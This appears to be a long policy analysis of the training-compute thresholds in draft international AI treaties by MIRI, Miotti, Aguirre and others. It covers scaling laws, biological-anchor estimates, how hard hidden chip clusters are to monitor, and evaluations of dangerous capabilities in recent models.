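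MIRI also expects training methods to improve during the one to two years it imagined would pass before a treaty takes effect. It cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, matching Grok 4 after two years would take a ninth of its compute, or about 5.6 × 10^25 FLOP. A drafter who only wanted to keep new models below Grok 4's level could therefore set the ban threshold more than fifty times higher than MIRI did.

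MIRI thinks progress is faster than threefold a year. In a December 2025 analysis, it suggested that the compute developers need to catch up with existing models might fall by a factor of 60 a year. At that rate, matching Grok 4 would take about 8 × 10^24 FLOP after one year and 1.4 × 10^23 after two, and a limit of 10^24 falls between the two. Starting from a more efficient model gives a similar limit even if progress is only threefold a year. DeepSeek's base model took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so matching it a year later would take about 10^24. The limit is therefore reasonable if methods improve very fast, or if the aim is to stay below the most efficient models of 2025. It is much harder to justify if the reference model is Grok 4 and progress is threefold a year.

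### Driving towards a cliff in fog

Finally, MIRI argues that setting the limit too high is worse than setting it too low. A limit that is too low deprives people of useful AI until someone raises it, but one that is too high may let someone build ASI, which nobody can undo. MIRI compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, when the right decision is to brake hard. Scher (2025) had used the same comparison in an August talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*.

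The driving comparison works well against the view that governments should carry on until they have proof of danger. But a driver who brakes stops where the car is and doesn't reverse, which for compute would mean a ban on anything larger than Grok 4. To justify a limit 500 times lower, MIRI has to add that the cliff is moving towards the car, because better methods keep reducing the compute that a dangerous model would need. The analogy therefore supports 10^24 FLOP only if better methods reduce that compute by a large amount.

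Another option is to proceed more slowly and watch for signs of danger. Scher and colleagues consider a version of this, waiting and pausing later. They reply that nobody can reliably predict dangerous capabilities, and that delay makes a later pause harder to enforce, since more chips will be in more places and governments may have built secret data centres. These are good reasons to stop early, but they give little guidance on how far below the frontier to stop.

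A simple inequality shows what the choice between two lines depends on. The lower line is better if

Δp × L > ΔB

where Δp is the extra probability of catastrophe under the higher line, L is the loss if the catastrophe happens, and ΔB is the benefit that only the higher line would allow. If L is the death of 8 billion people, a Δp of just 0.01 percent amounts to 800,000 expected deaths. MIRI can therefore be quite unsure about the danger and still prefer the lower line.

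Scher and colleagues often cite a 10 percent chance that AI causes human extinction, which they consider unacceptable. That figure supports having a treaty, but it isn't Δp. Bans at 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP would both prevent the catastrophe if the danger point is at 10^28 and people obey them, and both would fail if it's at 10^23. The choice between them matters only if the danger point is between the two limits, or moves there while the treaty is in force. Nobody has a good estimate of how likely that is, and MIRI doesn't offer one.

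The same reasoning could justify a lower limit, since a ban at 10^23 FLOP would be safer than one at 10^24. MIRI doesn't go lower because too low a limit would give up a great deal of value. It also wants the monitored tier to start high enough that hobbyists don't enter it by accident, and notes that models trained with 10^22 FLOP have so far seemed harmless. These are reasons to avoid very low limits, but a ban at 3 × 10^23 or 3 × 10^24 would satisfy them about equally well. MIRI calls its numbers a best guess and expects negotiators to revisit them.

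### Preventing superintelligence or freezing the frontier

MIRI recommends staying below the frontier as a precaution. Its main goal is to prevent ASI and any other unacceptably dangerous AI. It hopes that such systems are some way beyond the best existing models, which would leave room for safe improvements, but it doesn't know how much room there is. Someone who worries about jobs might support a ban this low for a different reason, to prevent any advance on today's models, because even a small improvement could put more people out of work.

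Both goals can lead to the same limit at first but would lead to different decisions later. Suppose researchers learned to predict capabilities during the halt and found that nothing dangerous was possible below 10^27 FLOP. MIRI would then have a reason to raise the limit, but the person worried about jobs would not. Or suppose methods improved until a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could outperform Grok 4 but was still clearly harmless. The person worried about jobs would want a lower limit, while MIRI could keep it unchanged. Negotiators would need to agree on the goal as well as the number, or they would disagree at the first review about whether to change the limit.

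A limit of 10^24 FLOP might not freeze capabilities. DeepSeek-R1 used only four times that much training compute, and if the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three a year, developers could match R1 within the limit after about 15 months. A developer with approval might therefore be able to train such a model by the time the treaty took effect.

Existing models could also help developers train better models within the limit. The draft counts only computation that adjusts a model's parameters, so the computation a large old model uses to write text for training a small new one doesn't seem to count. The approved list of methods could exclude this kind of training, but a treaty meant to freeze the frontier would need to make that exclusion explicit.

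### How the height of the line affects monitoring

The draft tries to enforce its limits mainly by keeping track of chips. Within 120 days, countries would have to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into declared facilities, where inspectors can see what the chips are doing. Smaller clusters could stay where they are, unmonitored. Scher and colleagues assume that the chips use 8-bit numbers and achieve 50 percent of their peak speed:

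16 × (1.979 × 10^15) × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s

10^24 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 730 days

The largest unmonitored cluster would therefore need about two years to reach the 10^24 FLOP limit. MIRI considers this longer than any previous training run, and possibly long enough for someone to notice. The same cluster could reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week. Reaching the limit would take about five years with 16-bit numbers and 40 percent utilisation, as in the first section's table.

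The greater risk is a larger cluster that someone fails to declare. The table repeats the calculation for hidden clusters of other sizes and gives the draft's assessment of how easily governments could find them.

| Hidden cluster | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 2 years | 200 years | poor |
| 100 H100s | 4 months | 32 years | fairly poor |
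| 1,000 H100s | 12 days | 3.2 years | unclear |
| 10,000 H100s | 28 hours | 4 months | probably good |
| 100,000 H100s | 3 hours | 12 days | good |

A developer trying to reach 10^26 FLOP in four months would have to hide 10,000 chips. Scher said in his talk that an H100 draws about as much power as an average home, so this cluster would use as much electricity as a town. Reaching 10^24 FLOP in the same time takes only 100 chips, which would fit in an ordinary building and cost around $3 million at the draft's 2025 prices. Governments might never find a cluster that small, so the ban is hardest to enforce against clusters just large enough to break it.

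A low training limit also means that inspectors have to monitor more people. If it is acceptable for an unmonitored cluster to reach the limit in 730 days, a ban at 10^26 FLOP would let anyone keep 1,600 H100s without monitoring. A ban at 10^24 would allow only 16, which according to MIRI is about what a well-funded university lab has. Scher's talk had proposed eight, but both written drafts set the cluster limit at 16. Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly because smaller clusters are harder to find, and they allow for a return to eight if necessary.

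MIRI acknowledges that higher limits are easier to monitor and that governments probably can't reliably detect clusters of 16 chips, but it gave this little weight, which makes sense given its fear of ASI. Governments could enforce a ban at 10^26 FLOP fairly well, but if ASI takes only 10^25, a company could build it legally. With a ban at 10^24, the same company would have to break the law, hide its chips and keep its staff quiet, even though the draft offers whistleblowers asylum and legal protection. A poorly enforced limit can still deter most developers, especially large companies with a lot to lose.

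The argument is weaker for governments. American and Chinese leaders would each have to trust that the other had no secret project, which is harder when inspectors might miss hidden clusters. If suspicion led one of them to withdraw, the low limit would protect nobody. MIRI would rely on intelligence agencies and short-notice inspections as well as declarations, but Scher and colleagues admit that they can't predict how well this would work. The weight given to monitoring should therefore depend on whether the main threat is a company that follows the rules or a state that secretly breaks them.

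### The cost to users and to safety research

If the treaty had taken effect when MIRI published it, companies could probably not have trained any of the leading models of 2026. MIRI accepts that the treaty would mean forgoing beneficial AI, but points out that people could keep using existing models, that the technical body could permit larger training runs for purposes such as medicine, and that research on specific applications would stay legal. These provisions would preserve much of what AI already does for people, but not replace what better general-purpose models might have added over several decades. MIRI doesn't try to estimate that loss.

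Some people who share MIRI's fears would rather continue training under strict controls, because more capable models could help researchers make AI safe. Scher and colleagues reply that early models of this kind may be unable to solve the problem quickly, and that models capable enough to solve it may be too dangerous to trust. The right limit probably depends on whether models somewhat stronger than today's can do useful safety research under supervision. If they can, a ban at 10^24 FLOP would deprive researchers of valuable help, but otherwise it would do little to slow safety research.

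### The political distance from existing law

A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that the 10^24 FLOP in the post on thresholds was far below the limits in the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, and that politicians might dismiss the proposal because those laws didn't consider such models to be at the frontier. The reader suspected that lawmakers had chosen their numbers for political feasibility. MIRI replied that it had concentrated on the safety analysis instead.

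The EU's threshold is ten times higher than MIRI's, but the political gap is wider than that difference. A company that crosses the EU's threshold has to test its model, while a company that crossed MIRI's would be committing a serious international offence. However, the EU and California chose their thresholds to pick out models for closer attention, so those thresholds are not evidence that a ban should be set equally high.

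In the version published in conference proceedings in July 2026, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) still write that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. They have sketched a gradual route in which the United States and China would first exchange information about their most powerful systems and notify each other of large training runs, and would agree on a ban only later. MIRI's summary adds that political will can appear suddenly, for example after a near miss. A draft written in advance would be useful then, but methods improve each year, so the longer a treaty is delayed, the riskier a limit of 10^24 FLOP becomes compared with 2025.

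### If far less compute is enough

Another reader of the LessWrong post thought someone might be able to build ASI with just 10^20 FLOP, which is a ten-thousandth of the ban threshold and a hundredth of the level where monitoring starts. One H100 running at full speed could do that much computation in about 28 hours, for less than $200 at 2026 rental prices. No government could police training runs this small, so the reader argued that a plan should not depend on policing them.

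Scher and colleagues concede that if methods keep improving at the historical rate, ordinary consumer computers will eventually become dangerous, and that monitoring them might be infeasible and would in any case be wrong. The draft therefore also bans research into more efficient training. Nobody currently knows how to build ASI with 10^20 FLOP, and the ban is meant to prevent anyone from finding out.

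In that situation, setting the compute limit at 10^24 FLOP instead of 10^26 would make almost no difference, because a ban at either level would fail. The treaty's success would depend on stopping the research. Scher called verifying a research ban one of the plan's weak points. Inspectors can count chips, but to enforce a research ban they would have to interview scientists, track where they work and hope that someone reports a secret project.

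## Where do other draft treaties put their lines?

In 2023, when GPT-4 was the largest known model, Miotti (2023) and Akash Wasil drafted a ban on training above 10^24 FLOP in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. MIRI proposed a ban at the same threshold two years later. Other drafts with much the same aim set the threshold as high as 10^27 FLOP, and some leave the number for others to choose.

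### A cap at 10^24 FLOP that covers use

The draft treaty by Miotti, of the campaign group ControlAI, sets two compute limits. Anyone who develops or uses a model above 10^21 FLOP would have to show that they follow safeguards such as risk assessments, security rules and outside audits. Above 10^24 FLOP, states would prohibit developing, deploying, transferring, possessing or using models, for both civilian and military purposes. The treaty would also ban human-level AI, however little compute it takes.

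The lower line is so low that one H100 could reach it in about a month, for $1,400 to $4,900 at 2026 rental prices. GPT-3, released in 2020, was trained with about 320 times as much compute, so a company using it to sort customer emails would have had to demonstrate safeguards.

The ban on use is the biggest difference from MIRI's draft, which lets people keep existing models. Training GPT-4 took about 21 times as much compute as the cap allows, so OpenAI would have had to withdraw it. By mid-2025, the ban on possession would also have covered anyone who had downloaded a large open-weight model such as Llama 3.1 405B.

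The treaty defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, but developers mostly train with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. A literal reading would exclude most of the computation the cap is meant to limit, so negotiators would have to rewrite the definition.

Miotti (2023) explains the choice of 10^24 in *Taking control*, a policy paper for the UK's AI Safety Summit that November, and describes the cap as "around the size of ChatGPT". This comparison is imprecise because ChatGPT is a product that has run on several models. GPT-3's training compute was about a third of the cap, and GPT-4's was 21 times the cap. The description probably refers to GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at its launch in 2022.

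The paper argues that AI was already close to human level. GPT-4 had scored at the 90th percentile on the American bar exam, and some leaders of AI companies expected human-level AI within a few years. The roboticist Hans Moravec had extrapolated in 1998 that computers would match the brain's processing power in the 2020s. Better methods would also keep making models more powerful at the same compute. These are reasons to set a cap at or below GPT-4's compute, but they don't explain why it should be a twentieth of that amount rather than a half or a hundredth. The paper's remaining reason is that a cap of 10^24 FLOP wouldn't affect most AI development, which needs far less compute. This is a reason not to set the cap too low.

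*Taking control* sets stricter rules than the treaty for the tier below the ban. Developers in that tier would need affirmative evidence that their models are safe, such as proof that a model can't deceive people on its own initiative. But Miotti concedes that experts don't know how to produce such evidence. If regulators applied the requirement strictly, nobody could meet it, and the ban would in effect begin at the lower line.

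### A cap just above the frontier

In his March 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, Future of Life Institute director Anthony Aguirre proposes banning training only above 10^27 FLOP. He notes in a footnote to the chapter "How to not build AGI" that this is more compute than any AI system had used by then, and that a better understanding of how capability grows with compute might justify a different number.

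An earlier essay started from GPT-4. Aguirre (2023), in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, argued that about 10^25 FLOP had proved enough to match typical people on a wide range of intellectual tasks, and that this level might separate human-competitive from superhuman AI. The essay points out that a rough estimate of the brain's computing speed, continued for 30 years, gives the same total:

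10^16 FLOP/s × (9.5 × 10^8 seconds) ≈ 10^25 FLOP

The match may be a coincidence, since estimates of the brain's speed are very uncertain. Using 10^15 FLOP/s, which is also within Aguirre's range, gives 10^24.

A September 2024 version of that essay proposed a cap at 10^26 FLOP, with registration above 10^25. The cap was twice the compute of Gemini Ultra, then the largest known model. Six months later, the largest was Grok 3, at about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, and the new cap of 10^27 was 2.2 times that. The cap had risen tenfold but was still about twice the compute of the largest known model.

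A treaty in force in 2024 would have held frontier training runs to the first cap. Without one, each redraft permits training at whatever scale companies have reached in the meantime. If GPT-6 Astra took close to 10^27 FLOP, it has almost reached the 2025 cap, and a redraft that moved up to the next power of ten would set the cap at 10^28.

Keep the Future Human also limits how fast an AI system may run. The earlier essay had based its speed limit on human thought. According to leaked figures, GPT-4 needed about 560 trillion operations to produce one token, and Aguirre estimated that seven tokens a second would keep up with a person:

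(5.6 × 10^14) × 7 ≈ 3.9 × 10^15 FLOP/s

That gave a limit of 10^16 FLOP/s, or about ten H100s at peak speed. The 2025 limit is 10^20 FLOP/s, ten thousand times higher. A system using as much compute per token as GPT-4 could generate about 180,000 tokens a second under this limit, as much as 25,000 people could think in the same time. The limit therefore can't keep a system near human speed, though it restricts how many copies of a model can work together as one system.

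Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* sort models below the caps by what they can do. If a model had two of three traits (high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence), its developer would have to register it before training and make a safety case (a structured argument that its risks are acceptably low) before release. If a model had all three, a national authority would have to approve its safety plan before training. Its developer would also be liable for any harm it caused, even without negligence, unless an exception applied, such as one for models at or below a tenth of the caps.

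The cap can be so high because Aguirre wants it mainly to prevent a runaway to superintelligence. He concedes that a compute limit is unlikely to prevent dangerous human-level AI unless it is quite low, so he relies on these liability and licensing rules to deal with that danger.

### Drafts that leave the number open

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty but gives no figure for its compute threshold. Developers above the threshold would face audits of their models, security and management. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models, would have to be convinced that each model poses no unacceptable risk. If they were not, the country concerned would have to ensure that the developer paused.

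The institutes would also set and revise the threshold and decide how to count compute. Scholefield and colleagues consider the institutes best placed to do this, and treat both the threshold's level and the counting method as open research questions. Leaving the number open is less risky here than in a draft with an automatic ban, because crossing this threshold leads to an audit first.

The treaty would still be hard to evaluate, because a government asked to sign couldn't tell whether the line would cover hundreds of models or two. Negotiators would also have to agree on which institutes decide. Scholefield and colleagues consider the United States and China essential members, but when they wrote, China had no official national institute, only five institutions that together did similar work.

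*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" and concentrates on enforcement. It describes chips with built-in limits on computation, a global chip registry, and controls on exports and production, which together would stop anyone from training above a set compute limit. It mentions 10^25 FLOP for training and 10^20 FLOP/s for clusters as figures that other proposals often cite, but adopts neither.

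They want an expert panel to keep revising the number, because better training methods would soon make any fixed number obsolete. They don't want to replace the line with tests for dangerous capabilities, because tests can miss dangers nobody has thought of.

The same registry and chip controls could enforce almost any line, but a lower line would take much more work because it means tracking smaller clusters. Governments would therefore need at least a rough number for the line before deciding how large an enforcement system to build.

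### The lines compared

The table compares each line with the largest known model when the draft appeared: GPT-4 in 2023, Gemini Ultra in 2024, Grok 3 in early 2025 and Grok 4 in late 2025.

| Draft | Line (FLOP) | What happens above it | Reference model or reason | Distance from the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, November 2023 | 10^21 | developers and users must show safeguards | compute as a proxy for capability | 0.00005 |
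| Miotti, November 2023 | 10^24 | ban on development, possession and use | "around the size of ChatGPT" | 0.05 |
| Aguirre, September 2024 | 10^26 | ban on training, plus a speed limit | GPT-4 as roughly human-level | 2 |
| Keep the Future Human, March 2025 | 10^25 | reports to a regulator | data needed to enforce the caps | 0.02 |
| Keep the Future Human, March 2025 | 10^27 | ban on training and release, plus a speed limit | larger than any system yet trained | 2.2 |
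| Scholefield and colleagues, 2025 | left to safety institutes | audits, and a pause if the risk is unacceptable | institutes are best placed to choose | depends on the number |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025 | not set | training stops | a fixed number would soon be obsolete | depends on the number |
| MIRI, November 2025 | 10^22 | approval and monitoring | existing models this size seem harmless | 0.00002 |
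| MIRI, November 2025 | 10^24 | ban on training | slightly below models near the state of the art | 0.002 |

Scholefield and colleagues list three more proposals in their review. Robert Trager and colleagues suggested in 2023 that developers should need a licence above 10^24 FLOP. In 2024, the campaign group PauseAI proposed a threshold that would cover models above 10^25 FLOP and any model likely to be more capable than GPT-4, with evaluations to determine whether a developer may continue. Tolga Bilge's 2023 treaty would let only a joint international laboratory train above 10^23 FLOP and would ban all training above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

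### Why the numbers differ

The caps differ partly because the proposals were written at different times. The 2025 cap in Keep the Future Human is a thousand times higher than Miotti's. The largest known model grew about 22-fold between the two drafts, which accounts for a little under half of the gap on a logarithmic scale. The remaining factor of about 46 reflects a different choice of where to set the cap relative to the frontier. Timing explains almost none of the thousandfold gap between Keep the Future Human and MIRI's proposal, which appeared only eight months apart.

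The ban also serves different purposes in these drafts. In MIRI's, it is one of the main safeguards against superintelligence, so the limit has to be low enough to work even if the drafters have misjudged the danger. In Keep the Future Human, the cap supplements liability and licensing, which apply to much smaller models. The proposals would therefore treat DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, differently. MIRI's draft would forbid anyone to train it, and Miotti's treaty would forbid anyone to keep a copy. Under Aguirre's tiers, its developer could train it after registering it, assuming that a regulator considered it strong in generality and intelligence but not in autonomy.

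A drafter who also limits how people run models can set a higher training limit, because governments could still restrict the use of a dangerous model after training. This works best for models that need large, monitored clusters, and would do little about a small open-weight model running on someone's own hardware. Miotti's treaty combines a ban on use with a low training limit, which suggests the aim was to undo the latest advances as well as prevent new ones.

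The drafts also count compute differently, so the same number can set different limits. *Keep the Future Human* includes data preparation, fine-tuning and the training of any parent model used for distillation. For the invented model in the second section, that gives 4.3 × 10^26 FLOP, compared with 7.2 × 10^25 for pre-training alone. A developer with the same ratio of total to pre-training compute would reach Aguirre's 10^27 FLOP cap with about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP of pre-training. The cap also applies to everything that contributes to an output, so two separately trained models of 6 × 10^26 FLOP each could not legally work together on an answer.

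### Whether an international project may cross the line

A treaty can set a low cap and still allow more capable AI to be developed if it lets one international project exceed the cap. Miotti's policy paper would give this right to a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC (AGI is AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks). Researchers from all the member countries would work in closed facilities on an isolated network, and share the benefits once they had evidence that they could build powerful systems safely.

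The treaty text has no such exemption. Miotti would have the members negotiate the creation of an agency to study highly powerful AI, but each member would also have to prohibit all development above 10^24 FLOP. That prohibition seems to cover any training above the limit that the agency did on a member's territory.

*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by Miotti, Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport, is meant to address extinction risk for at least 20 years. Aguirre describes it as more centralised than his own proposal, because it would channel all frontier development through a single international body.

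An exemption of this kind is hard to justify wherever the line is set. If models above the line are dangerous because nobody knows how to control them, they are dangerous whoever trains them, since an international staff with good security knows no more about controlling them than a company does. If instead the line is low enough for a careful group to cross safely, governments will want to cross it for their own medical or military projects, and will ask why only one organisation may do so.

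An exemption also weakens the public case for the treaty. A ban on anyone training such a model, even to cure cancer, is fairly easy to explain because the model could kill everyone. With an exemption, it is much harder to explain to a government why the model is too dangerous for its own scientists but suitable for somebody else's.

Supporters can reply that the danger depends on how people develop a model as well as on its size. Companies in a race have reasons to skip tests and release early. A project with no rivals could stop for a year to investigate a worrying result, and Miotti expects the cap to give MAGIC this freedom. One project also means fewer chances for something to go wrong. If n independent projects each have a probability p of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is

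1 − (1 − p)^n

If each project has a 5 percent risk, five projects have a combined risk of about 23 percent. A single project might reduce its risk below 5 percent by taking more time.

This works well where the danger comes from haste, theft or careless release, and it gives governments a reason to accept a shared project instead of several national ones. It does little if a sufficiently capable model would escape from any facility, and even a 5 percent chance of human extinction is far too high.

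The reply also depends on the project remaining the only one and on its members still trusting each other. Aguirre argued in the earlier essay that controlling superhuman AI would require a stable, shared centre of power, and that no such institution existed or was likely to exist soon. A finished model would also create pressure to use it and a temptation to steal it. Aguirre nevertheless endorsed *A Narrow Path*'s plan in 2025, but warned that it would take even more political will and coordination than his own plan.

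Scholefield and colleagues reject exemptions for an international research institute in their own treaty. They need one less because their treaty lets any developer continue under audit. If a treaty bans everyone else, the exempt project is the only remaining source of more capable models.

Bilge's treaty avoids much of the dilemma by giving the shared laboratory a separate limit. It treats competition above 10^23 FLOP as too dangerous and sets 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP as the limit nobody should exceed. The upper limit was about 1.2 times GPT-4's compute, so in 2023 the laboratory could have matched the largest model of the day but not gone much further. A framework convention by Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues has the same structure but defines its limits by "tolerable" and "unacceptable" levels of risk instead of FLOP. If a treaty includes an exemption, this version seems the most defensible,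 though negotiators would have to justify two limits.

*Taking control* points to another solution, since Miotti would let MAGIC build powerful systems once its researchers and world leaders had compelling evidence of safety. If MAGIC had to wait for that evidence before crossing the line, its exemption would do little more than lift the ban for one organisation first. But Miotti also wants MAGIC to do frontier research to find the evidence, and some of that research might require models above the line.

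### How far the drafts agree

Scholefield and colleagues found that proposals for international agreements widely support compute thresholds as a first filter, mostly set lower than those in EU and US rules. The proposals also generally expect the thresholds to be revised as methods improve. They agree much less on the details, including whether to count post-training compute, whether to add other measures such as parameter count, and whether developers must prove that a model is safe or regulators must prove that it is dangerous.

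In the review, the thresholds at which regulation would begin range from Miotti's 10^21 FLOP to PauseAI's 10^25. That range spans four orders of magnitude, includes GPT-3, and ends at about half of GPT-4's compute. The proposals all use compute as the measure, but their thresholds vary too widely to be much help to a negotiator choosing a number.

Even the agreement on compute is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of the drafts come from the same small group of people. Miotti and Bilge each drafted a treaty and then wrote *A Narrow Path* together. Al Ramiah and colleagues, who include PauseAI's Joep Meindertsma, took most of their enforcement mechanisms from researchers at MIRI. The review also covers researchers who doubt that governments could conclude any such treaty soon and would rather strengthen voluntary standards and existing institutions.

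## Can a line be set at the compute level where danger begins?

Nobody knows the danger point, the training compute at which a model would first have a specified dangerous capability. If negotiators knew it, they would have much less to argue about, because they could put the line there or a little below, whatever companies had already built. The best-known attempts to estimate something similar produced ranges ten to twenty orders of magnitude wide, while the lines in the drafts and laws run from 10^21 to 10^27 FLOP. Tests on real models have been more informative, and suggest that some worrying capabilities begin below 10^27 FLOP, and perhaps below 10^26.

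### From compute to harm

To estimate the compute level where danger begins, someone has to work out how well a model trained with a given amount of compute will predict text, what a model that predicts that well can do, and then how much harm could follow.

Researchers know most about the link from compute to prediction error. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that relates a model's error to its size and its data. A widely used one, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022, has the form

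L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the prediction error (the loss), N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict human writing perfectly. The other constants come from the fit. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* uses central values of 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β. With these values, ten times more compute removes about 30 percent of the avoidable error, L − E, if a developer divides the compute optimally between parameters and data.

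MIRI points out that scaling laws assume fixed algorithms and data quality, but both are improving quickly. The laws also describe only pre-training. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same pre-training loss, but o1 is much more capable.

A loss figure means little until someone connects it to tasks that people care about. Heim and Koessler note that larger models have done worse than smaller ones on some tasks, although for some of those the trend reversed at even larger sizes. Abilities can also seem to appear suddenly while the loss improves smoothly, because people often score a task as either right or wrong. Suppose an attack on a computer network takes 100 steps and fails if any step fails. A model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time succeeds in 0.6 percent of attempts. With 99 percent accuracy per step, the success rate is 37 percent, and with 99.9 percent accuracy it is 90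 percent. Someone who tested only the first model might conclude that the danger was far off.

The harm a model causes depends largely on things outside it, such as how many people want to attack, how skilled they are, and how good the defences are. A model that finds software flaws helps attackers break in and helps defenders fix the flaws, and which side benefits more may change from year to year. Raman and colleagues recommend judging an increase in risk against a base case, which for a biological weapon might be what a novice could do with a search engine. The compute level where danger begins therefore differs for each kind of harm, and it can change even if nobody trains another model.

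### Models that pass for human

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, tried to infer a model's capability from its loss without choosing a list of tasks. They reason that if an expert can't tell a model's work from a skilled person's, the model must be at least as competent as that person. Their measure is how much output the expert needs to see before being sure. If a chess model scores 250, a grandmaster needs to see 250 moves on average, more than most games last, to tell its play from another grandmaster's.

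For text, an ideal judge who knew all the probabilities would gain a little evidence from each token, and the average amount per token is equal to the avoidable error. A human judge is slower by some factor s. To reach 90 percent confidence, the judge needs to read about k tokens, where

k ≈ 1.76 × s ÷ (L − E)

Ten times as much compute reduces L − E by only 30 percent, which raises k by a factor of 1.4. For a model to go undetected for ten times as long, its developer needs about three million times as much compute. Modest disagreement about k or s therefore leads to enormously different estimates of the FLOP required.

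Epoch AI used this method to forecast AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. It took a scientific paper, typically about 5,600 tokens long, as its benchmark and polled its own staff for the values of k and s. The table shows the formula's results for those values, rounded to the nearest power of ten.

| Text that must go undetected (k) | Judge's slowdown (s) | Training compute |
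|---|---|---|
| 5,600 tokens | 53 (median) | 10^31 FLOP |
| 5,600 tokens | 290 (a poor judge) | 10^26 FLOP |
| 5,600 tokens | 9.8 (a good judge) | 10^36 FLOP |
| 2,000 tokens | 53 | 10^28 FLOP |
| 222,000 tokens | 53 | 10^41 FLOP |

Epoch AI calls the slowdown perhaps the most subjective of its inputs. The two extreme values here are the 15th and 85th percentiles from the poll, and between them the answer ranges from California's line to a billion times the compute of the largest reported training run.

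Barnett and Besiroglu proposed experiments to narrow the range. Volunteers would read a text one word at a time and signal when they were 90 percent sure whether a person or a model had written it. Researchers could also apply the method to chess or Go and compare the result with the compute that developers actually needed to master those games. Barnett and Besiroglu expected the experiments to remove several orders of magnitude of uncertainty. Even then, the remaining range would probably be wider than the gap between MIRI's ban and the largest models of 2026.

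In 2023 the method also gave some probability to levels below 10^25 FLOP, which companies had already reached without transforming the world. Barnett and Besiroglu weren't sure there was a principled way to correct for this, so they used a rough one. Because the method gives an upper bound, Epoch AI later adjusted the distribution again, moving every estimate two-sevenths of the way towards 10^25 on a logarithmic scale. An estimate of 10^32 would become 10^30. The largest training run at the time was roughly 10^25 FLOP, so even this theoretical estimate was adjusted by reference to an existing model.

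Individual forecasters who liked the approach gave wide ranges too. In the discussion of *A proposed method for forecasting AI*, one put the requirement at 10^30 to 10^35 FLOP using 2022 methods, with a hard upper bound of about 10^40. In the comments on *A compute based framework for thinking about the future*, another estimate was centred on 10^32 FLOP using 2023 methods, with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude.

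If the second estimate's distribution is bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 2 percent chance that world-changing AI requires between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP. This is the probability that matters for choosing between bans at those two levels. The estimate is one person's judgement, world-changing AI need not be catastrophic, and better methods have reduced the compute needed since 2023. Still, someone who accepted the estimate and expected such AI to be deadly would have a strong reason to prefer the lower ban.

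### Brains and evolution

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on AI timelines combined six estimates based on biology, known as biological anchors. One starts from the computation a human brain does while growing up, about 10^24 FLOP. Another starts from all the computation animals' nervous systems did over the course of evolution, about 10^41. For the other four, Cotra started from the size of the brain or the genome and estimated how much training a comparable model would need. According to Barnett and Besiroglu, the combined distribution covers more than 20 orders of magnitude.

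A range that wide includes MIRI's ban, the EU's line, the US line and the cap in *Keep the Future Human*, so it can't help anyone choose among them. A line at the middle of the later estimates, 10^31 FLOP, would restrict nobody, because it would be about ten thousand times the largest reported training run and reaching it would cost $14 trillion to $49 trillion at 2026 chip rents.

Another problem with the indistinguishability method is that it estimates the compute level by which a capability should have arrived, while a treaty needs a level below which the capability can't arrive. The method requires more than competence, because a model can be very good at Go, as Barnett and Besiroglu point out, and still play in a way that nobody would mistake for a human's.

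The gap between the two can be large. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because of the use of AI in research. Going by the largest reported training runs, models have therefore begun to speed up AI research with about a ten-thousandth of the compute in the table's first row. This falls short of transforming the world, but it is the capability that MIRI worries about most.

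### Dangerous capabilities in existing models

Testing a real model avoids the need to predict its capabilities from its compute. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than its earlier models, including filters for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and tighter security for the model's weights. Anthropic had not shown that Opus 4 could give a novice serious help with such a weapon, but could no longer rule this out.

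Outsiders don't know whether the first Claude model with these safeguards was above the US line. Epoch estimates its compute at 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above the line, while Nesov's revised estimate is about 7.5 × 10^25, which is below it. The model was almost certainly above the EU's line.

OpenAI's models are better evidence that a model trained with more compute isn't always more dangerous. OpenAI rated GPT-4.5, from February 2025, below its "High" level for biological and chemical risks. In August it treated GPT-5 as High, as a precaution. Epoch thinks GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5. But unlike GPT-4.5, GPT-5 could reason at length before answering.

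The evidence from smaller models is mixed. In September 2025 Anthropic applied the Opus 4 safeguards to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from its cheaper line of models, but did not publish the model's compute. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, it fine-tuned a copy to be as capable as possible in biology, and the copy still fell short of High. Together, these cases suggest that the danger point for help with biological weapons was between 5 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP with the methods of 2025. This range is rough because the two companies use different tests and definitions, but it is far narrower than any theoretical one.

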